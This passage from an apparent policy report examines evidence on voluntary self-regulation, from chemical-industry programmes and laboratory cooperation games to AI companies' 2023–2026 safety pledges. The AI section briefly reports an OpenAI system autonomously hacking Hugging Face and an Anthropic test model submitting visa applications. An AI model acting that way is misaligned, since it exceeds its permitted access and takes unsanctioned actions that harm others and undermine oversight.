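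The results are easier to reconcile if inspections and threats of prosecution are treated as different kinds of government pressure. Inspections let a regulator check whether a company is doing what it said. A company with no wish to change may promise to do so under threat of prosecution, then do the minimum once the danger passes. Regulators also threaten troubled companies more often than well-run ones, which could account for part of the difference. Short and Toffel argue that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement, particularly for companies that have often broken the law.

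In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, the scholar Salzman says there is plenty of evidence that heavy penalties improve compliance. Short told Ruvinsky that activists could do some of the monitoring, as "another set of eyeballs". This would work best for harms that people outside a facility can see or smell.

Toffel and Short's companion paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, measured abnormal events, the unplanned incidents in which a plant releases toxic pollution. Plants that promised to police themselves had fewer of these events afterwards, but only if they already had a clean record. Regulators responded by inspecting self-policing plants less. This saves effort if the plant is well run, but it also removes some of the surveillance that made such promises reliable. Among Michigan companies that produced hazardous waste, however, self-auditing made no significant difference to long-term compliance.

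### Cleaner measurements since 2020

Researchers have since found cases in which the pressure on polluters changed for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. In March 2020, for instance, the EPA announced that it would generally not penalise companies that missed monitoring and reporting duties because of the pandemic. Persico and Johnson (2021), in *The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, found that air pollution then rose more in counties with many sites in the Toxics Release Inventory than in counties with few. The companies' own plans do not easily explain the timing, but the pandemic disrupted so much else that month that some of the difference could have other causes.

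*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied American air monitors that run only once every six days, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. Satellite images showed that the air was dirtier on days when the monitors were off. A six-day cycle does not match the working week or the weather, so people were almost certainly responding to the monitors. Local governments issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they helped arrange the temporary improvement.

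The EPA also treats repeat offenders more severely. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effect of this policy using a model of how plants decide whether to invest in pollution control, fitted to the agency's records. In the model, ending the escalation while keeping total fines the same would raise the damage from pollution by 164 percent. Companies appear to respond to the prospect of harsher treatment well before they receive it.

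These studies give stronger evidence of cause than the comparison of states does, but they measure a different threat. They look at fines under existing law, which a company can avoid only by obeying. When the threat is a new law from Congress, an industry may be able to stop it, and each company can hope that the others will do the work. The evidence on that threat still relies mainly on indirect measures, such as membership in conservation groups. A better test might compare states where a bill narrowly passed one chamber with states where a similar bill narrowly failed.

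### From factory emissions to rare catastrophes

Of the five conditions, the threat of government action has the most statistical support, though the evidence is stronger for its effect on compliance than on the founding of programmes. The evidence for salience comes from Bhopal and the polls that followed, which cannot show what the industry would have done without an accident. The evidence on small fields is mixed. King and Lenox found that large companies joined more often, as Olson's theory predicts, but Arora and Cason found more voluntary cuts in industries with many competitors. None of these studies measured whether scientists endorsed a programme or whether insurers and large customers insisted on it. The trade association was a kind of gatekeeper, since companies had to accept Responsible Care to remain members, but it never used its power to expel them.

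King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants' emissions every year, but a programme that aims to prevent disasters is much harder to test because disasters are rare. Suppose that each of 100 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, and that a new code halves the risk. The chance of 20 years with no catastrophe at any of the plants would be 82 percent without the code and 90 percent with it, so 20 such years would be almost no evidence that the code worked.

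Small accidents happen often enough to count, which makes Toffel and Short's study of abnormal events more relevant to catastrophes than studies of routine emissions. But companies can prevent small accidents and still be at risk of a large one. Before the explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its plants were safe. Workers can avoid slips and falls by wearing the right boots, but preventing an explosion depends on factors such as the condition of valves and alarms.

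Companies' motives differ too. A factory can cut its emissions by a tenth and get credit for that tenth, and it sometimes saves money on materials. A company that gives up a dangerous line of work may lose the whole market to a rival and get no credit, because the disaster it helped to avoid never happens. Findings about why firms join programmes that cost them little may therefore be weak evidence about costly restraint. The finding that members make less effort when nobody checks them probably applies better, since a company has more to gain from cheating when the rule costs it more.

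Even in the chemical industry, researchers could check Responsible Care only because a separate law required both members and non-members to disclose their chemical releases. King and Lenox note that this industry is one of the most measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

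## Laboratory games and survey experiments

Researchers who run laboratory experiments don't need a disclosure law, because they can record every decision themselves and randomly assign who faces a threat. But they have to work with small sums of money and mostly student participants.

### A voluntary target backed by a tax

Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006), in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, tested whether a group will meet a pollution target to avoid a tax. At Cornell University, groups of six people played farms that pollute the same water. In each round, every participant chose how much to emit. Emitting 20 units earned the most money, but the group's target was 72 units, or 12 each. If the group met the target, nobody paid anything. If it missed, a tax applied for the next three rounds, and each participant paid 2,500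 tokens for every unit the group emitted above a set level.

Cutting emissions from 20 units to 12 cost a participant about 6,700 tokens a round, or 10 US cents. In the mildest version, the tax started at a group total of 66 units, so participants who emitted 12 units each during the three taxed rounds would each lose another 45,000 tokens. In a harsher version it started at 50 units, and they would each lose 165,000. All six participants were therefore better off if the group met the target voluntarily.

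But the tax was the same whether the group missed its target narrowly or completely, so a participant who expected somebody else to fail did best to cut nothing. Ten firms are in the same position if legislators will drop a bill only when all ten sign a code. In a third version of the game, the tax rose the further the group overshot, so cutting saved a participant money even if the group failed.

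| Version | Rounds out of 18 in which each of four groups met the target | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tax starts at 66 units, no talking | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| Tax starts at 50 units, no talking | 0, 5, 18, 0 | 5.75 |
| Tax grows with the overshoot, no talking | 0, 0, 0, 14 | 3.5 |
| Tax starts at 50 units, talking allowed | 18, 14, 18, 18 | 17 |

The averages make the silent groups look somewhat worse than they were. A group could not comply voluntarily while it was paying the tax, so one that missed every time had only five chances to comply.

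The threat reduced emissions. In five opening rounds with neither a target nor a tax, participants emitted about 20 units each. Under the mildest threat, they emitted about 15 units in the earlier voluntary rounds and 17 in the later ones. Under the harsher threat, they emitted 13 and then 14. However, no group had a target without a threat, so the experiment can't show how much participants would have cut if they had only been asked to.

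A minority of participants caused most of the failures. In the first voluntary round, 58 of the 72 participants who could not talk to each other cut their emissions by at least their share. Suter and colleagues suspect that most of the others had miscalculated. If each participant has an 80 percent chance of complying and nobody makes up for those who don't, a group of three will succeed 51 percent of the time, a group of six 26 percent, and a group of 20 about 1 percent. An agreement that needs everyone to comply can therefore fail even when nearly everyone is willing, and failure becomes more likely as the group grows.

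Talking made much more difference than a harsher tax. Groups in the last version could talk for up to five minutes before every fifth round, though they could not threaten or pay one another. They missed the target only once, because a participant typed the wrong number. They also shared the cuts almost equally, whereas Dawson and Segerson's model predicts that a few firms will make deep cuts and the rest will make none.

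The journal article that followed, *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010), concluded that the severity of the tax and the chance to talk were both critical. The 2006 results support the claim about talking better than the claim about the tax. Each version had four groups, and most of the apparent benefit of a harsher tax comes from one group that complied in all 18 rounds. The experiment also combined talking with a threat, so it doesn't show that talking alone would have been enough.

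### How likely the loss is

Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game in 2008 that comes closer to modelling a salient risk. Six students each received €40 and played ten rounds, and in each round they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each probability.

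| Probability of loss if the group fails | Expected earnings if nobody contributes | Earnings if everyone contributes €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Players in the bottom row faced only a 10 percent chance of loss and expected to earn more by ignoring the danger than by preventing it. They had good reason not to contribute, so the result does not show a failure to cooperate. The top row is more worrying, since half the groups failed to prevent a nearly certain loss that would cost each member far more than a fair share of the contributions.

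These results support part of the claim about salience. If an accident persuades people that a disaster is likely, they should be more willing to pay to prevent it. But Milinski and colleagues varied the stated probability of the loss, not how vivid it seemed. Their game therefore can't test whether a frightening event also makes people act when it gives them no new reason to think the danger is likely.

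People also contribute less when the benefit is further in the future. In a later version of the game, cooperation fell when Milinski's team delayed the reward by several weeks. It fell further when the benefit would go to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared uncertainty about that amount with uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be. Four hundred students played in groups of ten and could contribute poker chips to prevent a loss of €15 each. Before deciding, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge of their own.

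When students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups contributed enough. All ten did when the number was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the number required could be anything from 100 to 200, no group contributed enough to be sure of avoiding the catastrophe. Of the 20 groups that did not know the exact number required, 16 were certain to suffer the catastrophe and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of it.

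The prices in the game explain the collapse. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, and every chip contributed also earned each member €0.05. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players contribute 15 each, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by spending €6. If the number required is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group already has 100, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That chip costs €1 but is worth only 20 cents to the player who buys it, 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents from the payment. It is worth €2 to the ten players together. They would all gain if everyone bought more chips, but each would rather leave the buying to the others.

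By the same reasoning, an extra chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible numbers is narrower than about 16 chips. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with narrower ranges. When the number lay between 145 and 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the others had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group escaped.

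Players also became less likely to keep their pledges. In the 2012 experiment, 98 percent of the players who knew the number required contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When only the number was uncertain, 82 percent contributed less than they had pledged. They proposed higher group targets than the other players did but contributed about half as much.

Uncertainty about the amount needed harms cooperation less in longer games. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game in which players saw one another's contributions after each round. When groups knew they needed $120, 90 percent reached it. When the amount could be anything from nothing to $240, 30 percent still contributed $120. Some groups learned halfway through that the amount lay between $108 and $132, and 70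 percent of these reached $120, though with only ten groups in each version the improvement could be due to chance. Few of them contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed they had given enough.

Groups sometimes fail even when they know how much money they must contribute. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a later online experiment with 750 people. Every group reached a known target that required half of its money, but only 64 percent reached one that required three-quarters. When the amounts were uncertain, 80 percent of groups reached the easier figure and 28 percent reached the harder one.

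Most technology risks resemble the versions of these games in which players don't know the threshold for disaster. Nobody knows how many laboratories can handle a dangerous virus before one of them causes an epidemic, or how many steps towards a mirror bacterium scientists can safely take. Each organisation can assume that its own next step probably won't cause the disaster, and it will usually be right. Better evidence of how bad the disaster would be may not help much, because players in these games coped well with uncertainty about the size of the loss.

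People who write rules can avoid some of this problem by choosing a line themselves. The biologists of 1974 did not know which experiments would cause harm, but they listed the ones to postpone, so that everyone could recognise a breach. In the games with a known danger point, falling short brought an automatic loss, but a scientist who crosses a line drawn by colleagues may suffer nothing, so somebody has to impose a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such penalties for climate change and point to the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

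### Larger groups that cooperate as well as small ones

Economists study group size with a simpler game, in which each player divides some money between a private account and a common fund. Suppose every dollar in the fund pays each member 30 cents. A contributor loses 70 cents on each dollar contributed, whatever the size of the group. The group as a whole receives $1.20 for that dollar if it has four members and $30 if it has 100.

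Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran public goods games with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. When each dollar contributed paid every member 30 cents, the groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible result than the smaller groups did. When it paid 75 cents, group size made no significant difference. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, repeated the comparison with 1,110 members of the general public and found that making a group ten times larger raised its efficiency by 10 percent.

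These results contradict the simple claim that people cooperate less in larger groups, but they don't refute Olson. His argument depends on each member's return shrinking as the group grows, and in these games it stayed the same. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988), an earlier study, found that larger groups did worse when the return to each member also fell. Later evidence is less favourable to Olson. *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) found that groups of up to 100 provided a public good much as small groups did, even when a contribution earned its contributor almost nothing.

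Preventing an epidemic protects a scientist equally well however many colleagues also benefit, much as in the games where the return stays constant. But a laboratory that does a hundredth of the dangerous work can remove only about a hundredth of the risk, while one of two laboratories that split the work equally can remove about half. It therefore seems more useful to count those who do the dangerous work than the members of a profession.

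Contributions in the games also add up, so a group of 100 can do well even if 20 members give nothing. But when one defection is enough to ruin an agreement, as in 1939, each additional member is another who could ruin it.

### Talking, watching and punishing

A small field might help mainly because its members can talk to and watch one another. Suter's groups of six went from frequent failure to almost perfect compliance when they could talk. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software first made three players in each group contribute nothing and three contribute the maximum. Non-binding pledges made these groups much more likely to prevent the loss, because the richer players used them to signal that they would make up the difference.

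Yet Barrett and Dannenberg's players also exchanged pledges, and mostly broke them when they did not know where the danger started. I think the results differ because the players had different incentives to keep their promises. In Suter's game, a participant who expected the others to comply would trigger the tax and lose money by breaking the agreement, so talking only had to convince participants that the others would comply. In the games with an uncertain danger point, a player did better by contributing less even if everyone else kept their word. A meeting of laboratory directors may therefore achieve a lot if each already wants to restrain their laboratory's work provided the others do the same, but it will achieve much less if each would still gain by defecting.

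Members can change those incentives by punishing one another. In *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, Xu, Cadsby and colleagues compared groups of 4 and 40 in which players could pay to reduce another player's earnings. Punishment worked at least as well in the larger groups when each member's return from a contribution stayed the same, but it lost much of its effect when that return fell as the group grew. Players in such games can see exactly what everyone contributed, whereas in a real industry someone has to inspect the companies, which is harder with forty than with four.

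### Gatekeepers and respected scientists

None of these games included a journal, an insurer or an eminent scientist. Experiments on expulsion and on leadership test somewhat similar mechanisms.

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, let players vote to remove others from their group. Contributions rose to nearly everything the players had. This fits the claim about gatekeepers, and it suggests that the chemical industry's association gave up a way to raise cooperation by never expelling anyone. However, expulsion protects a group less well from a dangerous technology, because a laboratory that leaves an agreement can still cause an epidemic, while a player who leaves the game can no longer share in the common fund.

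In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007), one player contributed before the other. When only the first player knew how valuable contributions were, contributing in sequence increased the pair's total, because the second player took the first contribution as a sign that giving was worthwhile. When both players knew the value, contributing in sequence did not change the total.

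Scientists' endorsements could work in the same way, if colleagues learn something about a hazard when a specialist gives up valuable work because of it. Boyer and Cohen sent such a signal by signing the 1974 letter. On this account, a signature from a famous scientist with nothing to lose should persuade colleagues less. The leader in the game had better information but no title or prize, so the experiment did not test the effect of prestige itself.

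### Whether voluntary steps reduce support for a law

Firms can preempt a law only if the people who might demand one will accept something weaker. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with survey experiments that varied what voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured their demand for regulation.

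Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The responses of activists and officials are particularly informative because they know more about regulation than most voters and have more influence over whether a bill is introduced. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

Companies therefore have a political reason to restrain themselves, as the models of preemption assume. The result for full participation is also relevant to free-riding. If a programme loses much of its political value when one company stays out, each company has more reason to join, because its refusal could revive the demand for a law. Companies that have joined also have a reason to press the others to join.

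The same result should worry anyone who thinks the law would have protected people better. Unlike the consumers in Maxwell and colleagues' model, voters answering a survey don't save the cost of a campaign, so they must have had other reasons for becoming less supportive. They may have reasonably concluded that less of the problem remained, and they may also have overestimated what the programme could achieve.

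*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) provides evidence of the second kind of mistake. People became less supportive of a carbon tax when they could also choose a mild policy that enrolled households in green energy by default. The loss of support disappeared when the researchers explained how little the mild policy would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. If people judge company programmes in the same way, publishing how little a weak programme achieves would make the programme less likely to displace a law and would reduce the political credit companies get for adopting it.

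A change in survey answers does not necessarily lead to a change in the law. Respondents read about a programme once, without hearing from campaigners who think it inadequate. Legislators also respond to lobbying and accidents, not only to public opinion. The experiments concerned environmental programmes, whose results people can sometimes see for themselves, unlike the results of a programme to prevent a rare disaster.

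### From students to companies

Suter's participants earned about $20 for an hour. Companies have far more at stake and can hire people to work out the consequences, so they should make fewer of the simple mistakes that ruined some groups. Students may still be a reasonable guide to how people reason about such choices. Fréchette (2015), in *Laboratory Experiments*, reviewed studies that gave the same economic games to students and professionals, and in most of the studies the two groups behaved in broadly similar ways.

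The experiments differ from industry more in the situation than in the people. In the laboratory, the tax followed automatically when a group missed its target. A company has to guess whether legislators will act, and it can pay lobbyists to make that less likely. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a threat they fully believe, which is probably stronger than most threats companies face. Five minutes of open discussion may also be harder to arrange in an industry, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

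Companies also differ from the players in these games because they compete with one another. A participant who held back in Suter's game lost a few cents, and the others did not become richer at that participant's expense. A company that holds back may lose customers to its rivals, which gives it a stronger reason to defect than any player had. But companies deal with one another for decades under their own names, while Hurlstone's players used pseudonyms and parted after ten rounds. A company that breaks a promise may suffer for it long afterwards, which should make some agreements easier to keep than the laboratory results suggest.

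## Joint commitments by AI companies, 2023–2026

A company that delays a new AI model may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that do not delay. Even so, the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have made several joint safety promises since 2023.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and report what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

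The companies had reason to expect rules soon. President Biden's officials called the heads of four AI companies to the White House in May 2023, and Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The commitments were narrower than they sounded, because in July they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the wording changed to models more powerful than the company's own best. The government later rescinded Biden's order, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

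The White House had also asked companies to set up or join a forum for sharing information. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members compare safety methods and warn one another about weaknesses in their models, but the Forum cannot stop a member from releasing a model. Because the White House had requested such a body, its founding is weak evidence of what the companies would have done unprompted.

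In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 explaining when a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The 16 included most of the leading American AI companies, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, and four more companies joined later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025.

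The governments hosting the Seoul summit had no comparable law ready to pass. The European Union did, and its member governments gave final approval to the AI Act on the day the companies signed. By then the companies could no longer prevent that law by making promises, so a wish to preempt legislation does not explain why they signed.

Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own in 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Its revised policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

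Anthropic's reasoning is a plain statement of the free-rider problem. Most of its main rivals had promised in Seoul to stop if they could not control the risks, so the reasoning also suggests that Anthropic had little faith in those commitments.

### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, so Wang and colleagues checked using public documents. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Leaks and press reports did not count, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

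The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those 11 included Meta and Nvidia, which both signed a new commitment at the White House in 2026.

A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have a good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights. Some commitments also fit poorly with the companies that signed them. Several companies that build few models of their own had to promise to protect model weights, and Meta was publicly releasing the weights of its main models at the time.

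The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. The Forum may have helped them, but its members were also the largest developers, with the most models to report on and the most staff to write the reports. Companies that signed early also scored higher, partly because all six Forum members were among the seven that signed in July 2023.

The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed anything. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, before and after it began. But Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only after they had signed. A company that had always tested its models would get the same score as one that started because of the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within six months what they have done about each promise, and say what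 they would not have done otherwise.

### From Hassabis's proposal to the Dumfries House Principles

In June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary 30-day review window in which national security agencies could examine the AI systems most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave officials no power to block a launch.

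The following month Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called on the United States to create an organisation, based on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, that would test the most powerful models before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because testing requires expensive experts and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

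Public alarm rose sharply in September. An OpenAI system acting autonomously had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says this incident set off the latest push for safety. It also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI, the top scorer on the 2023 commitments, had ignored its own staff's security concerns months earlier. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic early in September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him.

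Trump called warnings about AI "hoaxes", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science". The next day OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body like the one Hassabis had proposed.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had hoped for federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead with a joint body without the government and hoped to launch it by early 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting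 safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

A separate agreement reached the White House first. On 29 September Trump signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then drafted the text.

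The signers of the Joint Commitment promised four steps, including "robust internal controls" over what their models can do, an independent outside auditor to judge whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. The commitment counts as self-governance under the test of whether private actors took the first step and could have declined, because a chief executive wrote the draft and two large companies stayed out.

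Officials have become more involved since then. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, held its first official meeting in October. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of such incidents "will not be tolerated", but Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that attendees discussed no new laws or rules.

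On 4 December a British charity, the Ditchley Foundation, published ten Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles had gathered AI leaders in September. Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, and humans should remain accountable for it. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop them.

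### Whether anyone can enforce the promises

The Standards Authority had shown no sign of opening by early December 2026. The agreements that do exist have few means of enforcement.

| Arrangement | Companies | Who checks | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–2024 | 16 | Nobody appointed | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Nobody appointed | None |
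| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | Auditors hired by each company, and its board | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | No published list of signers | Nobody appointed | None |
| Standards Authority (planned) | 3 founders | The Authority and certified auditors | Undecided |

Accounts of the Dumfries House Principles differ on whether anyone signed them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in listing companies as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names only "participants" and says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

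Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding". It had no deadlines until December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have a team monitoring model safety, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding" but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, describes the pledges as still voluntary and points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

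Outside audits are an improvement on the self-assessments that Responsible Care members at first carried out. But each AI company will hire its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to polluting factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. As a result, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. The AI companies could copy this arrangement by paying into a common fund whose managers choose the auditors.

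Existing laws can also give a voluntary promise legal force. Since January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine those that don't follow their own. A company that repeats its voluntary promises in that framework risks a fine for breaking them. Federal law also forbids companies from misleading consumers, so a company that falsely claims to have passed an audit could face legal action. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack.

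### Whether law was coming or had stalled

The Standards Authority's three founders asked for federal oversight and planned a private body only when they couldn't get it, so a wish to preempt regulation does not explain the Authority well. They may have wanted a body that would hold their competitors to the same rules, or they may have hoped that the rules would favour them, and they could have had either motive without a threat of regulation.

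The Joint Commitment looks more like preemption, though the threat of federal regulation was weak. Congress was deadlocked, and Trump promised on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle" the technology. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, firms can remove a weak threat with a small gesture, and this one was fairly small. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

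The text of the accord fits less well with the idea that companies hoped to avoid legislation altogether. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" in time, and companies with that hope would have had little reason to agree to this. They might have accepted it if they thought a law copied from their own promises would be milder than one written by somebody else.

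The companies could also have been looking beyond the government then in power. Americans were about to elect a new Congress, and the Democrats won control of it in November. Several states were passing AI laws, the European Union already had one, and courts were hearing lawsuits. A company could reasonably have expected little federal action on AI in 2026 but much more in 2027.

It is hard to infer a company's motive from the order of events. Meta, for example, refused in 2025 to sign the European code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act, and a year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the American accord. He may have preferred rules he could write himself, or the events of September may have changed his mind. Internal messages about what Meta expected Congress to do would be much better evidence than the dates.

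The evidence about what happened after the signing is somewhat clearer. The September text set no deadlines, but the companies accepted some after a meeting with the task force. Regular attention from officials seems to have made the promises more specific, even though they were not proposing a law. Similarly, Short and Toffel found that factories kept their promises more often when inspectors visited.

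### How many companies would have to agree

Three companies are planning the Standards Authority, and six signed the Joint Commitment. The small number of companies surely helped Zuckerberg's idea go from a dinner to a signed text in about a week. Under the accord, auditors report to each company's own board. The accord does not let one company inspect another, as American nuclear operators do through their institute, although Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

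Companies other than the signers, including Microsoft, Amazon and smaller firms such as Cohere in Canada and Mistral in France, also develop AI models. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best American ones. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. If its developer later joins an agreement, that does not affect the copies already in circulation.

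The number of companies that must agree depends on the commitment. If three large developers test their models properly, people are safer from those companies' models whatever anyone else does. A joint slowdown, however, holds back the most advanced models only until an outsider catches up. If the members stop improving their models for a year and the best outsider is eight months behind and continues at its usual speed, the outsider catches up after eight months and leads for the remaining four. The members could stop for longer without being overtaken if the outsider depends on copying their latest models, because it would have nothing new to copy.

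Chinese companies have made safety promises too. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed their own through an industry alliance. A joint slowdown would need much more trust between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump also said the AI race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place".

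Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so its signature adds less to an agreement among developers than the company's size suggests. As a supplier, however, it could do something that no developer can.

### Who could shut a careless developer out

Training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed by Nvidia. Many developers rent these chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Any of these suppliers could refuse to serve a developer that failed an agreed safety test, and a developer that lost its computing power would have to stop training.

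Nvidia and the cloud companies have little reason to use their leverage over AI developers. Nvidia sells more chips when developers race, and Huang dismissed the danger two weeks before he signed the Joint Commitment. Among the cloud companies, Google builds its own frontier models, Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI. If one of them cut off a rival developer for safety reasons, the rival would suspect a commercial motive and probably sue. None of them is known to have made its service conditional on a joint safety standard.

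Insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI risks. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. An exclusion leaves a company to bear its own losses, which may make it more careful, but gives it no guidance on what to do. The nuclear operators' insurer has more influence because it offers cover and charges less for a well-run plant.

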